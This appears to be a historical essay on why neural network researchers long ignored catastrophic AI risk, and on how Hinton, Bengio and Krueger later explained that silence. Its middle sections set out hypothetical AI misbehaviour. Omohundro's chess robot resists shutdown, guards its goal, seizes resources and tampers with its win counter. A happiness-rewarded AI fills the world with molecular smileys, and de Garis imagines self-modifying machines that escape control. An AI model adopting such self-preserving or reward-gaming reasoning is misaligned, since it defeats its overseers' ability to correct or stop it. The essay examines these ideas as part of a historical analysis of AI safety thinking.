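| Michael Dyer | Language, partly with neural networks | About 2100 or later (gave no odds) | Certain loss of human dominance |
| Tim Finin | Computer science | In 100 years | One in a thousand |
| Donald Loveland | Theorem proving | In over 100 years | 95% eventually |
| Kevin Korb | Machine learning | 2200 | Expected machines to behave reasonably |

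There is no clear link between when these researchers expected human-level AI and how dangerous they thought it would be. Anderson expected it very soon and saw no danger, while Dyer and Loveland thought it was about a century away and expected machines to replace or dominate people. The sample is small and self-selected, and the answers are not quite comparable. Nilsson was talking about this century, while Loveland was talking about the distant future and thought people were safe from takeover this century.

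The people who dismissed the danger mostly gave reasons that would apply equally well whether human-level AI was near or remote. Pat Hayes, a well-known researcher in symbolic AI, called the idea of extinction "ludicrous". He imagined a superintelligent machine as an unworldly boffin that answers questions and has no ambitions unless somebody builds them in. Anderson argued that any intelligence makes mistakes, so ten people with pitchforks and copies of last year's best AI could always unplug the newest one. William Uther, another computer scientist, thought it wasn't hard to build in an off switch, though Wiener had already pointed out that an off switch only helps people who realise in time that they need it.

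A few people did worry less because they thought advanced AI was remote. Uther thought superintelligent machines were far enough away that the problem wasn't urgent, and that a small number of researchers should think about it. The clearest case is Plaisted, who told Kruel that he had long asked himself such questions and was surprised that others were not more concerned. But the problems of AI seemed so difficult at the moment that he wasn't worried. Plaisted was not a neural network researcher, but one could easily have thought the same. Hinton later said he had once believed human-level AI was decades away.

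Dyer fits this explanation less well. He worked partly with neural networks and thought human-level AI would take until about 2100 or longer. Yet he also thought it a "foregone conclusion" that people would lose their dominance, and that they would avoid extinction only if their "robot masters" decided to keep some of them. He said all this when a stranger asked him by email. His distant date may still help to explain why such opinions seldom came up unprompted.

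## Network researchers who warned, and why few colleagues listened

Before 2012, Hugo de Garis, Steve Omohundro, Jürgen Schmidhuber and Shane Legg, who had all worked on neural networks or close to them, raised on their own initiative the prospect of machines surpassing or dominating people. They differed greatly in standing, tone and argument, but few neural network researchers took up what any of them said.

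### De Garis and his artificial brains

De Garis, an Australian who started out in theoretical physics, published his warning where AI researchers were likely to see it. In *What If AI Succeeds?* (de Garis, 1989), he predicted that within two generations researchers would know how to use computers with as many artificial neurons as a human brain. He expected politics to center on whether people or "artilects" (artificial intellects) should be the dominant species, and called for a world conference on the question. The article appeared alongside pieces on expert systems in AI Magazine's *Vol. 10 No. 2* (1989). The magazine belongs to AAAI, the association that set up the Asilomar panel 19 years later.

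He gave the argument in more detail in *The 21st. Century Artilect* (de Garis, 1990), where he named connectionism as the route to such machines. He compared AI researchers to the nuclear physicists of the 1930s, few of whom thought hard about nuclear war when they learned that uranium atoms could split. But he wrote that a bomb is "totally stupid" and that people control it.

De Garis worried about a machine that experiments on its own structure, making random changes and keeping those that work. People would not be intelligent enough to predict how a change would affect a mind cleverer than their own, so they could only wait and see. One of the changes might remove any sympathy for humans that the designers had built in. He accepted that people could build fairly intelligent machines that stayed obedient, but he thought it naive to expect obedience from a machine that redesigned itself.

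He also noticed that a self-improving machine can judge a change to one of its parts by some higher standard, but has nothing higher by which to judge a change to its highest standard. In biological evolution, the standard is survival. De Garis thought artilects might have to use the same standard, and would then become good at surviving, whatever their builders had wanted.

In the 1990s he tried to build an artificial brain himself, at the Japanese telecommunications laboratory ATR. *"CAM-Brain" ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project* (de Garis, 1996) describes the method. He had already evolved small networks that made a simulated four-legged creature walk, turn, peck at food and mate, with a separate network for each behaviour. To produce many more networks, he grew them in a grid of simple cells. A string of instructions such as "extend", "turn left" and "split" travels down a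 trail of cells, and each instruction takes effect at the end. Trails that collide form a connection. The computer scores each finished network on a task, then alters and recombines the strings that produced the best networks.

De Garis hoped for hardware that could update 100 billion cells a second. A network that fills a million cells and needs 500 steps would then take:

(1,000,000 × 500) / 100,000,000,000 = 0.005 seconds

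Testing 100 networks in each of 100 generations would take 50 seconds. The project's goal was a billion neurons by 2001.

This kind of evolution needs only a score, so it can produce systems too complicated for anyone to design or understand. De Garis considered this its great strength, though he admitted the products "tend to be black boxes". He was therefore deliberately working towards the sort of machine he had warned about. "I feel I am part of the problem," he says in *Hugo de Garis*, an undated profile on Ben Goertzel's website, and so he felt obliged to warn the public.

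De Garis's artificial brain project ended badly. Broderick (2002), in *the exciting and dismal life of Hugo de Garis*, passed on de Garis's own account to a mailing list. Starlab, a Belgian laboratory, bought one of the four machines that existed, but turning it on often cut the power to the building. Starlab did not pay the full price, so the engineer who had designed the hardware switched the machine off over the internet. De Garis had seen it run for about a month by the time the laboratory went bankrupt in 2001.

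His predictions meanwhile became more dramatic. In *The Artilect War*, a paper for a 2008 conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), de Garis forecast a war late this century between "Cosmists", who want to build artilects, and "Terrans", who would rather kill the Cosmists than risk extinction. He expected billions of deaths, a number he got by extending a graph of deaths in major wars, from 1 million in the Napoleonic Wars to 20 million in the First World War and 50 to 100 million in the Second. Three wars are too few to establish a trend, and the graph has no data point for the sixty years after 1945, when no war killed as many people as the Second World War. The forecast also depends on artilects looking achievable by late this century and on people splitting into armed camps over them.

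### Omohundro's chess robot

Omohundro reached a disturbing conclusion with far fewer assumptions. He had published a paper in 1987 on algorithms that could do some of the work of neural networks more efficiently. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), which came out in the proceedings of the 2008 AGI conference, argues that even a machine with a harmless goal will behave harmfully unless people design it carefully. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives a ten-minute version about a robot that only wants to play chess:

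1. The robot chooses whichever actions are most likely to achieve its goal. It may use neural networks, logical rules or anything else.
2. Improving itself helps with almost any goal, because a better learner performs better from then on. If people try to prevent this, their barriers become more problems to solve.
3. A careless improvement could change the goal. The robot therefore has reason to work out exactly what its goal is and to state it clearly for its later versions.
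4. It protects that goal from interference, because a future version that preferred burning books would play less chess.
5. It resists being turned off, because a robot that is off plays no chess.
6. It acquires space, time, energy and matter, which are useful for nearly everything. Nothing in the goal makes it care who gets hurt.

Omohundro called these tendencies drives, meaning that they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". He also expected the robot to remove inconsistencies from its preferences. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis can drive in circles for ever, spending petrol on every leg and ending up no better off. Economists have shown that an agent without such weaknesses acts as if it gives every outcome a value and picks the action with the highest expected value:

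expected value of an action = sum of (probability of each outcome × value of that outcome)

An example with invented numbers shows why the robot resists being turned off. Suppose it values each game at 1 and would play another 1,000 games if it stayed on. Resisting has only a 5% chance of success and takes effort that the robot counts as a loss of 10 games. Resisting is then worth 0.05 × 1,000 − 10 = 40, while submitting is worth 0. The robot therefore resists, even though nobody gave it an instinct for survival or a dislike of people. This fills a gap in Norbert Wiener's comparison of machines with slaves by explaining how a machine that started with no wishes of its own could come to resist its owners.

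The argument assumes that the robot knows it has a plug and cares about games far in the future. The chess programs of 2008 searched only through board positions, which did not represent the plug. A robot that valued only the current game would also have little reason to resist being turned off afterwards. These points do not refute Omohundro's claim, which he restricted to sufficiently powerful systems, but they explain why someone training digit readers could find it irrelevant. Mark Waser, another writer on general AI, objected in the same year that intelligent systems would tend towards ethical behaviour, and if he were right, the sixth step would fail.

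Omohundro and de Garis made almost opposite predictions. De Garis thought that people would lose control because the machine would make random changes that put its own values at risk, while Omohundro thought they would lose it because the machine would protect its values too well. A machine that followed Omohundro's reasoning would never make those random changes. But their disagreement was no reason for a network researcher to relax, since people would be in trouble in either case if the machine's values were bad.

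### Schmidhuber and Legg

Schmidhuber was the most eminent network researcher of the four. In 1997 he and Sepp Hochreiter introduced long short-term memory (LSTM), a network that can learn from events far apart in a sequence. In earlier networks of this type, the error signal used for training typically shrank at every step back through time. A signal that keeps 90% of its strength at each step has only 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%, left after 100 steps. LSTM's memory cells let the signal pass through at full strength.

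He also worked on machines that improve themselves. From 2003 he described the Gödel machine, a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only once it has proved that:

expected reward if it rewrites now > expected reward if it carries on searching for a better rewrite

This offers an answer to de Garis's question about the highest standard. The machine judges every change, including a change to its own goals, by the goals it has at the time. The proof does not protect people if those goals are bad for them. In 2006 Schmidhuber published an article observing that the intervals between major events in history seemed to be shrinking towards zero within a few decades, and asking whether this was merely an effect of how people remember the past. In 2011 he told Alexander Kruel that he did not expect anyone to be able to guarantee that all such machines would be friendly. A colleague who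 agreed with him would therefore have had little to do about the danger.

USI's *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), the notice of Legg's doctoral defence in Lugano, lists Schmidhuber as his co-advisor. Legg's main advisor was Marcus Hutter, who devised AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfect learner. AIXI considers every computable explanation of what it has observed and gives each a weight of about:

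2^(−length of the explanation in bits)

An explanation that is 10 bits longer gets about a thousandth of the weight. AIXI then chooses the actions with the greatest expected reward. It needs infinite computing power, so nobody can build it, but Legg could use it to prove things about extremely intelligent machines in general. One of his results is that no prediction algorithm can be both simple and extremely powerful.

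In the last chapter of the thesis, Legg asked whether building such machines is a good idea. He argued that the consequences would be so large that even a small chance of seeing the machines in the foreseeable future justified preparing, though he did not claim to know that they were coming. Ethical debates can take centuries, so waiting until the machines were obviously near would be too late.

Legg and de Garis started from the same estimate of the brain's processing speed, so their difference in tone is easy to see.

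| | Connections | Signals per second in each | Total per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg (cortex only) | 10¹⁴ | 100 | 10¹⁶ |
| De Garis (whole brain) | 10¹⁵ | 10 | 10¹⁶ |

Legg warned that nobody would know how much computing power a simulation needed until one worked, and calculated that if the estimate was 100 times too low, the hardware would take another ten years to arrive. De Garis calculated that an "artilect" (artificial intellect) the size of an asteroid could process 10⁵² bits a second, 10³⁶ times as many as a brain, and called it "godlike". He added that somebody would first have to work out how to make it intelligent.

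Legg also wrote in 2008 that truly intelligent machines were close to a taboo topic among researchers, who considered them science fiction and assured the public that the best computer was perhaps as clever as an ant. He blamed the broken promises of earlier decades, after which any talk of human-level machines met with disapproval. His account is better evidence than most later recollections because he wrote it before he had any success to look back on.

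### The institutes and the mailing lists

People who wanted to discuss the danger mostly did so outside the field. Legg named the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, where Eliezer Yudkowsky was a research fellow, as perhaps the leading organisation on the subject. Its 2007 Singularity Summit attracted the roboticist Rodney Brooks and Google's Peter Norvig. But Legg noted that none of Yudkowsky's work had yet appeared in mainstream peer-reviewed journals.

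The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who ran the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, argued in *When Machines Outsmart Humans* that human-level AI might well arrive within half a century, though he admitted that the history of AI was full of broken promises. The journal Futures printed the article with a set of replies, but few neural network researchers probably read it there. Bostrom and Yudkowsky also co-wrote a chapter, *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*.

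Much of the argument took place on mailing lists. In *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, Finney (1997) shared de Garis's Wired interview with the Extropians, a list for people with high hopes for technology, and compared his scenario with that of the roboticist Hans Moravec. Superhuman machines were an accepted topic there, but a network researcher would have had to find the list and then read through much about other futuristic subjects.

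### Smiling faces

An exchange in June 2006 between Yudkowsky and Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison is one of the best records of the disagreements on these lists. Like Yudkowsky, Hibbard was worried about superintelligent machines, and in *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2005) he called for a public movement to regulate them. He believed that minds work by reinforcement learning and that the safest course was to reward machines for human happiness.

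In 2001 Hibbard proposed building into AI the ability to recognise happiness from faces, voices and body language. Yudkowsky used this proposal in a draft chapter as an example of how AI could fail, suggesting that the machine might produce tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces. Hibbard (2006) objected in an email, *Re: Two draft papers*, which also reproduces Yudkowsky's side of the argument. He thought the scenario contradicted itself, because it assumed a machine clever enough to rule the world but unable to distinguish a person from a picture of a smiling face.

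Yudkowsky answered that the machine could easily tell them apart, but the question was which of them it would count as happiness. In his example, the machine learns from three human smiles, marked "yes", and a dozen dogs, cats, boats and cars, marked "no". It later encounters 18 new things, including some of kinds it has never seen.

| New item | What the designers want | What the machine might learn |
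|---|---|---|
| Human smile | Yes | Yes |
| Molecular smiley | No | Yes |
| Dog, cat or boat | No | No |
| Galaxy or tiny factory | No | No |

Both columns fit the original examples perfectly, as do all 2¹⁸ (262,144) possible ways of sorting the 18 items. The machine's response to a smiley therefore depends on how it generalises, and more intelligence does not automatically make it generalise as its designers would. Yudkowsky made the same point with the story of a tank detector that had learned to recognise the weather instead of tanks.

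If the machine does count smileys, it can raise its count enormously by making them. If each were a thousandth of a millimetre across, a trillion would fit into a cubic centimetre, more than a hundred times the number of people alive in 2006.

By then Hibbard had changed his proposal. The machine would keep relearning what happiness is, and would be rewarded for agreeing with people about it. Yudkowsky replied that it might then make tiny speakers that chirped "Yes! Good job!" Hibbard was unconvinced, because people constantly rely on one another to use words such as "human" in roughly the same way, and he saw no reason why a machine that learned from them could not do the same.

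Hibbard was right that such a machine would know what people meant by happiness, but it would act on that knowledge only if its reward depended on what people meant, and a reward has to come from something the machine can measure. Omohundro discussed the same problem with his chess robot. If its goal is to maximize a counter of games won, it can change the counter instead of playing chess. He thought the solution was to state the goal in terms of what one wants to happen in the world. That is manageable for chess, which has rules for who has won, but Hibbard and Yudkowsky could not agree on how to state what counts as human happiness.

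Yudkowsky had shown that the failure was possible, but not that every machine trained by reward must fail in this way, which Hibbard kept asking him to demonstrate. Hibbard did not think anyone could prove that a machine would stay friendly forever, and considered "more likely" about as good as one could get. This was a serious technical disagreement about the same difficulty as the bicycle that rode in circles, and reinforcement learning researchers could have contributed a lot to it. But the two men argued on lists devoted to AGI and the transformation of humanity, and spent much of the debate on which of Hibbard's papers Yudkowsky should quote.

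### How each side saw the other

Network researchers who heard a warning probably heard de Garis's first, because he sought publicity and got it. His biography for a seminar at the Krasnow Institute calls him "the creator of several research fields". A profile on Goertzel's website reports that a computer scientist asked about him, "So is he truly insane or not?" The profile praises his courage but calls his science much more convincing than his politics. It also criticizes most of his colleagues for keeping to narrow problems and ignoring the big issues.

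Even his technical claims met resistance from other network researchers. According to Fandom's *Hugo de Garis*, he and his colleagues argued that neural networks had failed to produce intelligent behaviour because they were too small, a claim that the network researcher Igor Aleksander rejected. De Garis was partly right, since much larger networks turned out to be much more capable, but they learned by backpropagation, not evolution. In the 1990s, though, he was promising a billion neurons within a few years, which must have reminded anyone who remembered the perceptron of the inflated promises made for it.

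The people who warned of catastrophic risk often had a low opinion of neural networks. Yudkowsky told Hibbard that a network the size of a planet would make the same mistake as the tank detector if given the same examples. He also did not think reinforcement learning was enough for intelligence. Hibbard did, but he was "not happy to be named as an advocate of artificial neural networks", and considered networks without feedback certainly inadequate. In their chapter, Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine a bank whose program discriminates by race. If the program is a complicated neural network, the bank may find it nearly impossible to discover why, but it could inspect a decision tree (a series of simple questions) much more easily.

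That criticism was fair, and network researchers had been making it themselves for years, but it gave them little reason to join the discussion. If networks could not lead to general intelligence, the people building them did not need the warning. Otherwise, the advice seemed to be to use another method, and nobody knew of one that worked. Omohundro avoided this problem by making an argument that did not depend on the method, but it gave network researchers nothing in particular to change.

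### Merits, presentation or source?

De Garis's presentation clearly hurt him. Someone who thought a world war over artilects was absurd could easily dismiss his much better point about machines that modify themselves. But Omohundro and Legg wrote soberly and predicted no war, and they do not seem to have reached many more network researchers. Their choice of audience may matter more than their tone. Omohundro spoke at a conference for people who already wanted to build general AI. Legg's warning came at the end of a highly mathematical thesis. *Machine super intelligence* (estropico, 2009) reports that he won the $10,000 Canadian Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence Prize after finishing the thesis. In an outline of one of his talks from The Lecture List, the question of whether to build a superintelligent machine also comes last.

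Schmidhuber was a well-established network researcher, yet he told Kruel that most of his colleagues did not think the risks relevant at the time. The fact that warnings came from outsiders therefore does not fully explain why few researchers listened.

Few network researchers seem to have examined the warnings closely enough to find a flaw, so it is harder to say that the warnings failed on their merits. The arguments did have flaws. They showed that a capable machine with a badly chosen goal could be dangerous, but they gave no good estimate of how likely anyone was to build one, and the networks of 2008 had neither long-term goals nor any understanding of off switches. The proposed remedies were also unappealing, since De Garis wanted the beginnings of a world government and Yudkowsky wanted proofs about machines that nobody knew how to design. A researcher working on speech recognition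 could have accepted every step of Omohundro's argument and still had nothing to do differently.

Legg also acted on his concern through DeepMind, which he founded with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman in 2010, according to Wikipedia's *Shane Legg*. The company set out to build general AI using neural networks and reinforcement learning. When Google bought it in 2014 for about $400 million, DeepMind made an AI ethics board a condition of the sale, according to *Superintelligence FAQ*. Owning a company that Google wanted gave Legg and his co-founders leverage he had lacked when he could only ask colleagues to take the danger seriously.

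## How researchers later explained their silence

Since 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and a younger researcher, David Krueger, have tried to explain why people who built neural networks paid so little attention to catastrophic risk. Only Hinton and Bengio can say what they were thinking, but both were recalling decades-old opinions after ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in November 2022, had helped to change their minds. Other leading researchers still think there was nothing to worry about.

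### Hinton thought there was plenty of time

Hinton left Google in spring 2023 and began to warn the public. Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers* quotes him as saying that a few people had believed machines could become smarter than people, but he had thought this was "30 to 50 years or even longer away". That same week, according to Fortune (2023), he told MIT Technology Review that he had "suddenly switched" his views.

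In earlier decades Hinton apparently expected an even longer wait. Joshua Rothman, who profiled him for The New Yorker, says in WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton* that Hinton used to think it might take 100 years and that people had plenty of time to sort the problem out later.

Hinton was blunter about himself by June 2025, when he said in a podcast interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025) that he had been "quite slow to understand some of the risks". Autonomous weapons had always seemed an obvious danger to him, but machines that surpassed people had not, although others had seen that risk 20 years before. Asked how he could have missed it, he answered that the networks of 20 or 30 years ago were so much worse than people at vision, speech and language that worrying about them "seems silly". This is a good reason for not worrying, but it isn't quite a recollection of what he thought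 at the time, because he did not say that he had considered the danger in 1995 and rejected it.

He says he changed his mind when he realised that digital networks have an advantage over brains. Thousands of copies of one network can each study different data, then tell the others how to change their weights, so that every copy learns what any of them has learned. People have to use sentences. Bengio, in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, an essay from 2023, gives the rate of human speech as 39 bits a second. At that rate, reading out AlexNet's 60 million weights would take most of a year, assuming 16 bits for each weight:

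(60,000,000 × 16) / 39 ≈ 24.6 million seconds ≈ 285 days

A connection that carries a billion bits a second can copy a network's weights in about one second. That was already true of AlexNet in 2012, and people could copy the weights of simulated networks long before then, so this advantage can't have changed Hinton's mind by itself. He also had to believe that networks were nearly as capable as people, a conclusion he told WNYC Studios he had reached "very recently".

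Another Fortune (2023) article quotes Hinton consoling himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have." That may excuse building the technology but not keeping quiet about its risks, because if somebody else was going to build it anyway, a warning was one of the few useful things he could have added.

### Bengio and motivated reasoning

In his essay, Bengio describes most of his career, which began in 1986, as a pure pursuit of knowledge. He did not think about harmful uses because the results "seemed so far from human capabilities". He thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away. He and his colleagues assumed that such a distant technology would work quite differently from their own systems, which made it hard to design safety measures for it. They also expected society to enjoy large benefits first.

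Bengio's account so far is much like Hinton's, but he then describes reading a draft of *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell's 2019 book about losing control of machines whose objectives differ from ours. He understood the argument intellectually but went on feeling good about his work, "somehow looking the other way". To accept it fully, he would have had to question the value of what he had done, and he thinks people who want to see themselves as good tend to dismiss such thoughts. In TIME, he compares the experience to believing you have acted well all your life and then learning that you were building a bomb. In Goldman (2026), *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, he uses the psychologists' term "motivated cognition" and says that people don't "even allow certain thoughts to arise" if those thoughts threaten their idea of themselves.

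This is different from a mistaken forecast. Someone who has merely got the date wrong should change it when better evidence arrives. With motivated reasoning, unwelcome evidence gets less weight because it is unwelcome. One simple way to write this is:

new odds = old odds × (strength of the evidence)^w

The strength of evidence is how many times more likely it would be if the danger were real. A person updates by multiplying their odds by the strength raised to the power w. An even-handed person has a w of 1, and a motivated one has a lower w for bad news. Suppose two researchers both start with a 10% belief in the danger, or odds of 1 to 9, and then see three independent pieces of evidence, each with a strength of 3, for a combined strength of 27. The even-handed researcher ends up at odds of 3 to 1, or 75%. A colleague with a w of 0.2 ends up at about 18%, and can sincerely report having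 considered all the evidence.

The two explanations lead to different kinds of regret. In *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* (Zhao, 2025), Hinton distinguishes guilty regret, for something you knew was wrong when you did it, from regret in hindsight. He denies the guilty kind and says that with the same knowledge he would do the same again. Bengio is harder on himself, saying "I should have been seeing ahead" (24/7 Wall St., *AI Pioneer Admits*, 2026).

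Bengio's admission that he was "looking the other way" refers to the years around 2019, though it is often taken to explain the whole silence. He attributes most of the earlier silence to how distant the risk seemed and how weak the systems were. That makes sense, because people have a motive to suppress a thought only if it threatens them, and a network that read cheques in 1995 did not threaten researchers' pride in their work or their belief in its benefits.

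It is also hard to tell what finally changed Bengio's mind. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he says he knew some of the safety arguments but "didn't take it seriously" until he thought about the future of his children and grandchild, which suggests that more than evidence was holding him back. But ChatGPT had just been released. He first looked for its failures, then within a month or two was impressed, and he cut his forecast for human-level AI from decades or centuries to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. That new forecast alone could have led him to take the risks seriously.

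### Krueger on the culture of the field

In *Facing AI extinction*, a 2023 comment piece for New Scientist, David Krueger calls the main causes of the silence "cultural and historical". He argues that by 2012, several rounds of hype had come to nothing, and most AI researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded. They had narrowed their ambitions to particular tasks, such as autonomous driving. When outsiders raised the danger, researchers dismissed them as ignorant, though in his experience the researchers often didn't know the arguments either.

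Krueger was an outsider until 2013, so his account of the earlier period is an inference. He did not expect human-level AI in his lifetime, and he assumed the experts had good reasons not to worry about extinction. If many people assumed the same, the experts' silence would have reassured them, whether or not the experts had thought about the risk.

He is a much better witness to what came next. In 2013 he began a master's degree at the University of Montreal, with Bengio as one of his supervisors. He thought deep learning researchers might have good answers, or might be looking forward to machines replacing humanity, but he mostly found that they hadn't thought much about it. He remembers telling labmates over drinks that superhuman AI would probably eat the Earth, which they seemed to find insane.

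The subject became harder to avoid after Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. Krueger recalls Bengio blaming the press coverage on people reading too much science fiction, and objecting that whales have bigger brains than humans but aren't superintelligent. An argument on the group's mailing list ran to 66 replies, 11 of them from Bengio. He soon came to think it was probably good for a few people to work on the problem. By about 2016, when Krueger told strangers at conferences that he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, they would listen politely and then tell him about their own work on computer vision.

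Krueger spent a decade losing this argument and later initiated a public statement about extinction that leading researchers signed, so he has a stake in how people tell this history. Still, Bengio broadly agrees with him. Bengio says in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that he had been interested in the topic for about a decade by 2023. Krueger's point about narrow ambitions doesn't fit Bengio, Hinton or Richard Sutton well, because none of them gave up on understanding intelligence in general. It better fits the many researchers who worked on cars or speech.

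### The view that nothing needs explaining

All these explanations depend on the assumption that researchers missed something. If the danger wasn't real, or nobody could reasonably have seen it, then network researchers had good reason to say little about it, and their silence needs no psychological explanation.

The more modest version of this view is that the worry was unfounded at the time, whatever is true now. *The Doomsday Invention*, a 2015 New Yorker article, reported that many prominent researchers considered Bostrom's views implausible or a distraction from nearer problems, partly because AI could "barely guide robots to open doors". The case for dismissing the worry was even stronger in 1995. Hinton accepts a similar view of his own past, which is why he feels no guilt.

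Yann LeCun goes further and thinks the worry is unfounded even now. He shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, so ignorance of the technology can't explain his view. According to Hinton, LeCun argues that people will stay in control because they build these machines and will build them to be obedient. Wright adds that LeCun believes researchers understand their models well enough to rule out large, harmful surprises. Sutton and Michael Littman also remain unworried.

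The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of neural networks, disputes a different part of the case. In May 2026, Hinton told an audience in New York that companies were creating new beings that would be much smarter than people. *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports Marcus's reply that the companies are creating "interactive fiction", trained to predict the language of actual beings. Such a program can write what a frightened person would write without being afraid.

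If LeCun is right, the alarm needs explaining rather than the silence. Psychological reasons for the alarm are also easy to find, such as the way fluent text makes a program seem more like a person than it is, or a grandfather's fear for a small child. Bengio concedes that biases probably still affect his own thinking. Identifying either side's motives does not settle which side is right.

LeCun's argument depends heavily on how well people understand what they build, and Wright has a good objection to it. On standard questions that test whether someone can work out what another person believes or feels, GPT-3, from 2020, got 40% right and GPT-4 got 95%, though nobody had designed it to have that ability. Gaining an unexpected ability is different from taking over, but researchers who didn't foresee the ability can't be so sure they would foresee a takeover. Marcus may be right that language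 models have no inner life, which would answer Hinton's talk of beings. But a system can do harm without an inner life, as Norbert Wiener's bottle factory did when it ruined its owner.

Even if the worry was always unfounded, that doesn't explain why neural network researchers seldom said so before 2012. People who think a well-known fear is groundless often say so, and these researchers did after 2014. They seldom did earlier probably because hardly anyone was asking them.

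### Hinton's memories and a record from 2015

A reason someone had at the time is different from one they find later by looking back. Hinton described the second kind to WNYC Studios, though he was talking about how a writer picks the next word. He said that the writer has no idea why a word came to mind, but that "retrospectively, you can make up a story", and that the story probably has some truth in it.

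A 2015 conversation with Hinton can be compared with the later account. A reporter for The New Yorker overheard him talking to Bostrom at a Royal Society conference in London, and then asked him whether people could control AI. The magazine printed the conversation in *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015).

| Subject | Hinton in 2015 | Hinton from 2023 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| When AI would arrive | "No sooner than 2070" | Had thought it 30 to 50 years away or more |
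| What it would do | Political systems would use it to terrorise people | Had thought it would be mainly good |
| Whether people could control it | Less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones | Was slow to recognise the risk |
| Why he did the research | The prospect of discovery was "too sweet" | Somebody else would have done it |

Hinton's later account gets the date about right, since 2070 was 55 years away in 2015, but it seems to understate his awareness of the risks. He told Zhao "I wasn't very aware of the risks", yet he had already compared controlling an AI to a child controlling its parents. He may have been thinking of the 1980s when he spoke to Zhao, or he may have meant that he was slow to see the danger as close, since he told the podcast he had only recently recognised a risk "that might be coming quite soon". If he meant the second, the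 statements are compatible, but a reader who had only the later ones would get the wrong idea of what he believed in 2015.

Geoffrey Hinton's stated reasons for doing the research have shifted. In 2015 he told Nick Bostrom that he could give "the usual arguments", but that his real reason was the appeal of discovery. In 2023 he said he consoled himself with the common argument that someone else would have done the work if he hadn't.

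Hinton made a smaller slip of the same kind about his view that people should build AI to care for them as a mother cares for a baby. Zhao reports that he had held this view for only a few months. The proposal may well have been new in 2025, but in 2015 he had already mentioned a baby and its mother as an exception to his rule about control, and attributed it to biological hardwiring. People easily lose track of when they first had an idea, and the gap here was only ten years, compared with 38 between 1985 and 2023.

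Nobody can check Bengio's explanation in this way. People don't write down that they are avoiding a thought, so a letter or interview from 1998 would be unlikely to record his motive. His account is believable partly because it is unflattering, though someone who has changed his mind also has some reason to make his earlier self look blind.

### What the years after 2012 rule out

Many of the conditions that might have kept network researchers quiet disappeared in the few years after 2012. Google bought Hinton's company for $44 million in 2013. By 2015, according to The New Yorker, Google's network misidentified 4.8% of the photographs in an ImageNet test, while people misidentified about 5%. Discussing the danger had also become more respectable. After a meeting in Puerto Rico in January 2015, many prominent researchers signed an open letter calling for work to make AI "robust and beneficial",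 and researchers applied for safety grants funded by $10 million from Elon Musk.

In public, Hinton, Bengio and LeCun mostly played down the risk of losing control of AI for about another decade after 2012. Each proposed cause of the earlier silence implies a prediction about those years.

| Proposed cause | Prediction for the years after 2012 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Low standing | Researchers speak up once they are respected | Mostly wrong |
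| Fear of sounding like the perceptron's publicity | Warnings become easier as bold claims come true | Mostly wrong until 2023 |
| Small, weak systems | Worry grows with ability | Right, but late |
| A distant date | People speak when their forecasts shorten | Right for Hinton and Bengio, wrong for Sutton |
| Separation from those who warned | Worry spreads once the two groups meet | Partly right |
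| Motivated reasoning | Resistance lasts as researchers gain more to lose | Right until 2023 |

Low standing is the weakest explanation for why the silence lasted. By 2019 Hinton, Bengio and LeCun had won the highest award in computer science, and none of them needed a reviewer's approval to give an interview. Memories of the perceptron are only a slightly better explanation. Researchers were making large claims for deep learning and companies were paying for them, so it was odd to be embarrassed only by the claim that it might be dangerous. Hinton still had to contend with people who called the threat science fiction, and he says in an oral history for the University of Edinburgh that this is why he concentrated on it when he left Google.

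The weakness of the systems explains the timing better, but only if language was the ability that mattered. Networks had already matched people at labelling photographs in 2015 without frightening their builders, partly because people can always discount a new result. In October 2014, for example, the MIT researcher Tomaso Poggio predicted that machines would need at least another twenty years of basic research to describe what was in a picture. A month later, Google announced a network that wrote captions. Poggio told The New Yorker that the network was only associating objects with words and did not understand what it saw, though he allowed that human intelligence might work the same way.

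Hinton's case is the best evidence that researchers kept quiet because they thought AI was far off. In 2015 he already doubted that people could control a more intelligent machine, but he did not campaign about it until 2023, when his forecast had changed though he held the same opinion about control. He was also retiring. He told Zhao that he had always planned to leave Google at 75, and had timed his New York Times interview so that he could speak freely. The best evidence against the idea that distant forecasts explain the silence is Sutton, who in 2015 gave a 25% chance that AI would arrive by 2030 and only a 10% chance that it never would. He had much less reason than Hinton to think the question could wait, and he still considers the fears overblown.

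Contact with the people who warned about the risks had a limited effect. Bengio argued with Krueger by email and read Russell's book, but changed his research very little. The contact did move him from scorn to mild approval, and he already knew the arguments when ChatGPT surprised him. According to Krueger, many deep learning researchers dismissed Russell as a representative of old-fashioned AI, although he had co-written the field's standard textbook.

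Motivated reasoning would explain the long delay well. Deep learning had been the underdog for years, and researchers who had just seen it succeed would not have wanted to learn that its success might be dangerous. But motivated reasoning does not explain the change in 2023, when the field had more money and prestige to lose than ever, unless the evidence had become too strong to dismiss.

Despite these failures, each cause may still have been important before 2012. Researchers could have kept quiet in 1998 for fear of ridicule and in 2018 because their work was going so well. But the failures do rule out any account in which removing one obstacle would have been enough to get researchers to discuss the risk.

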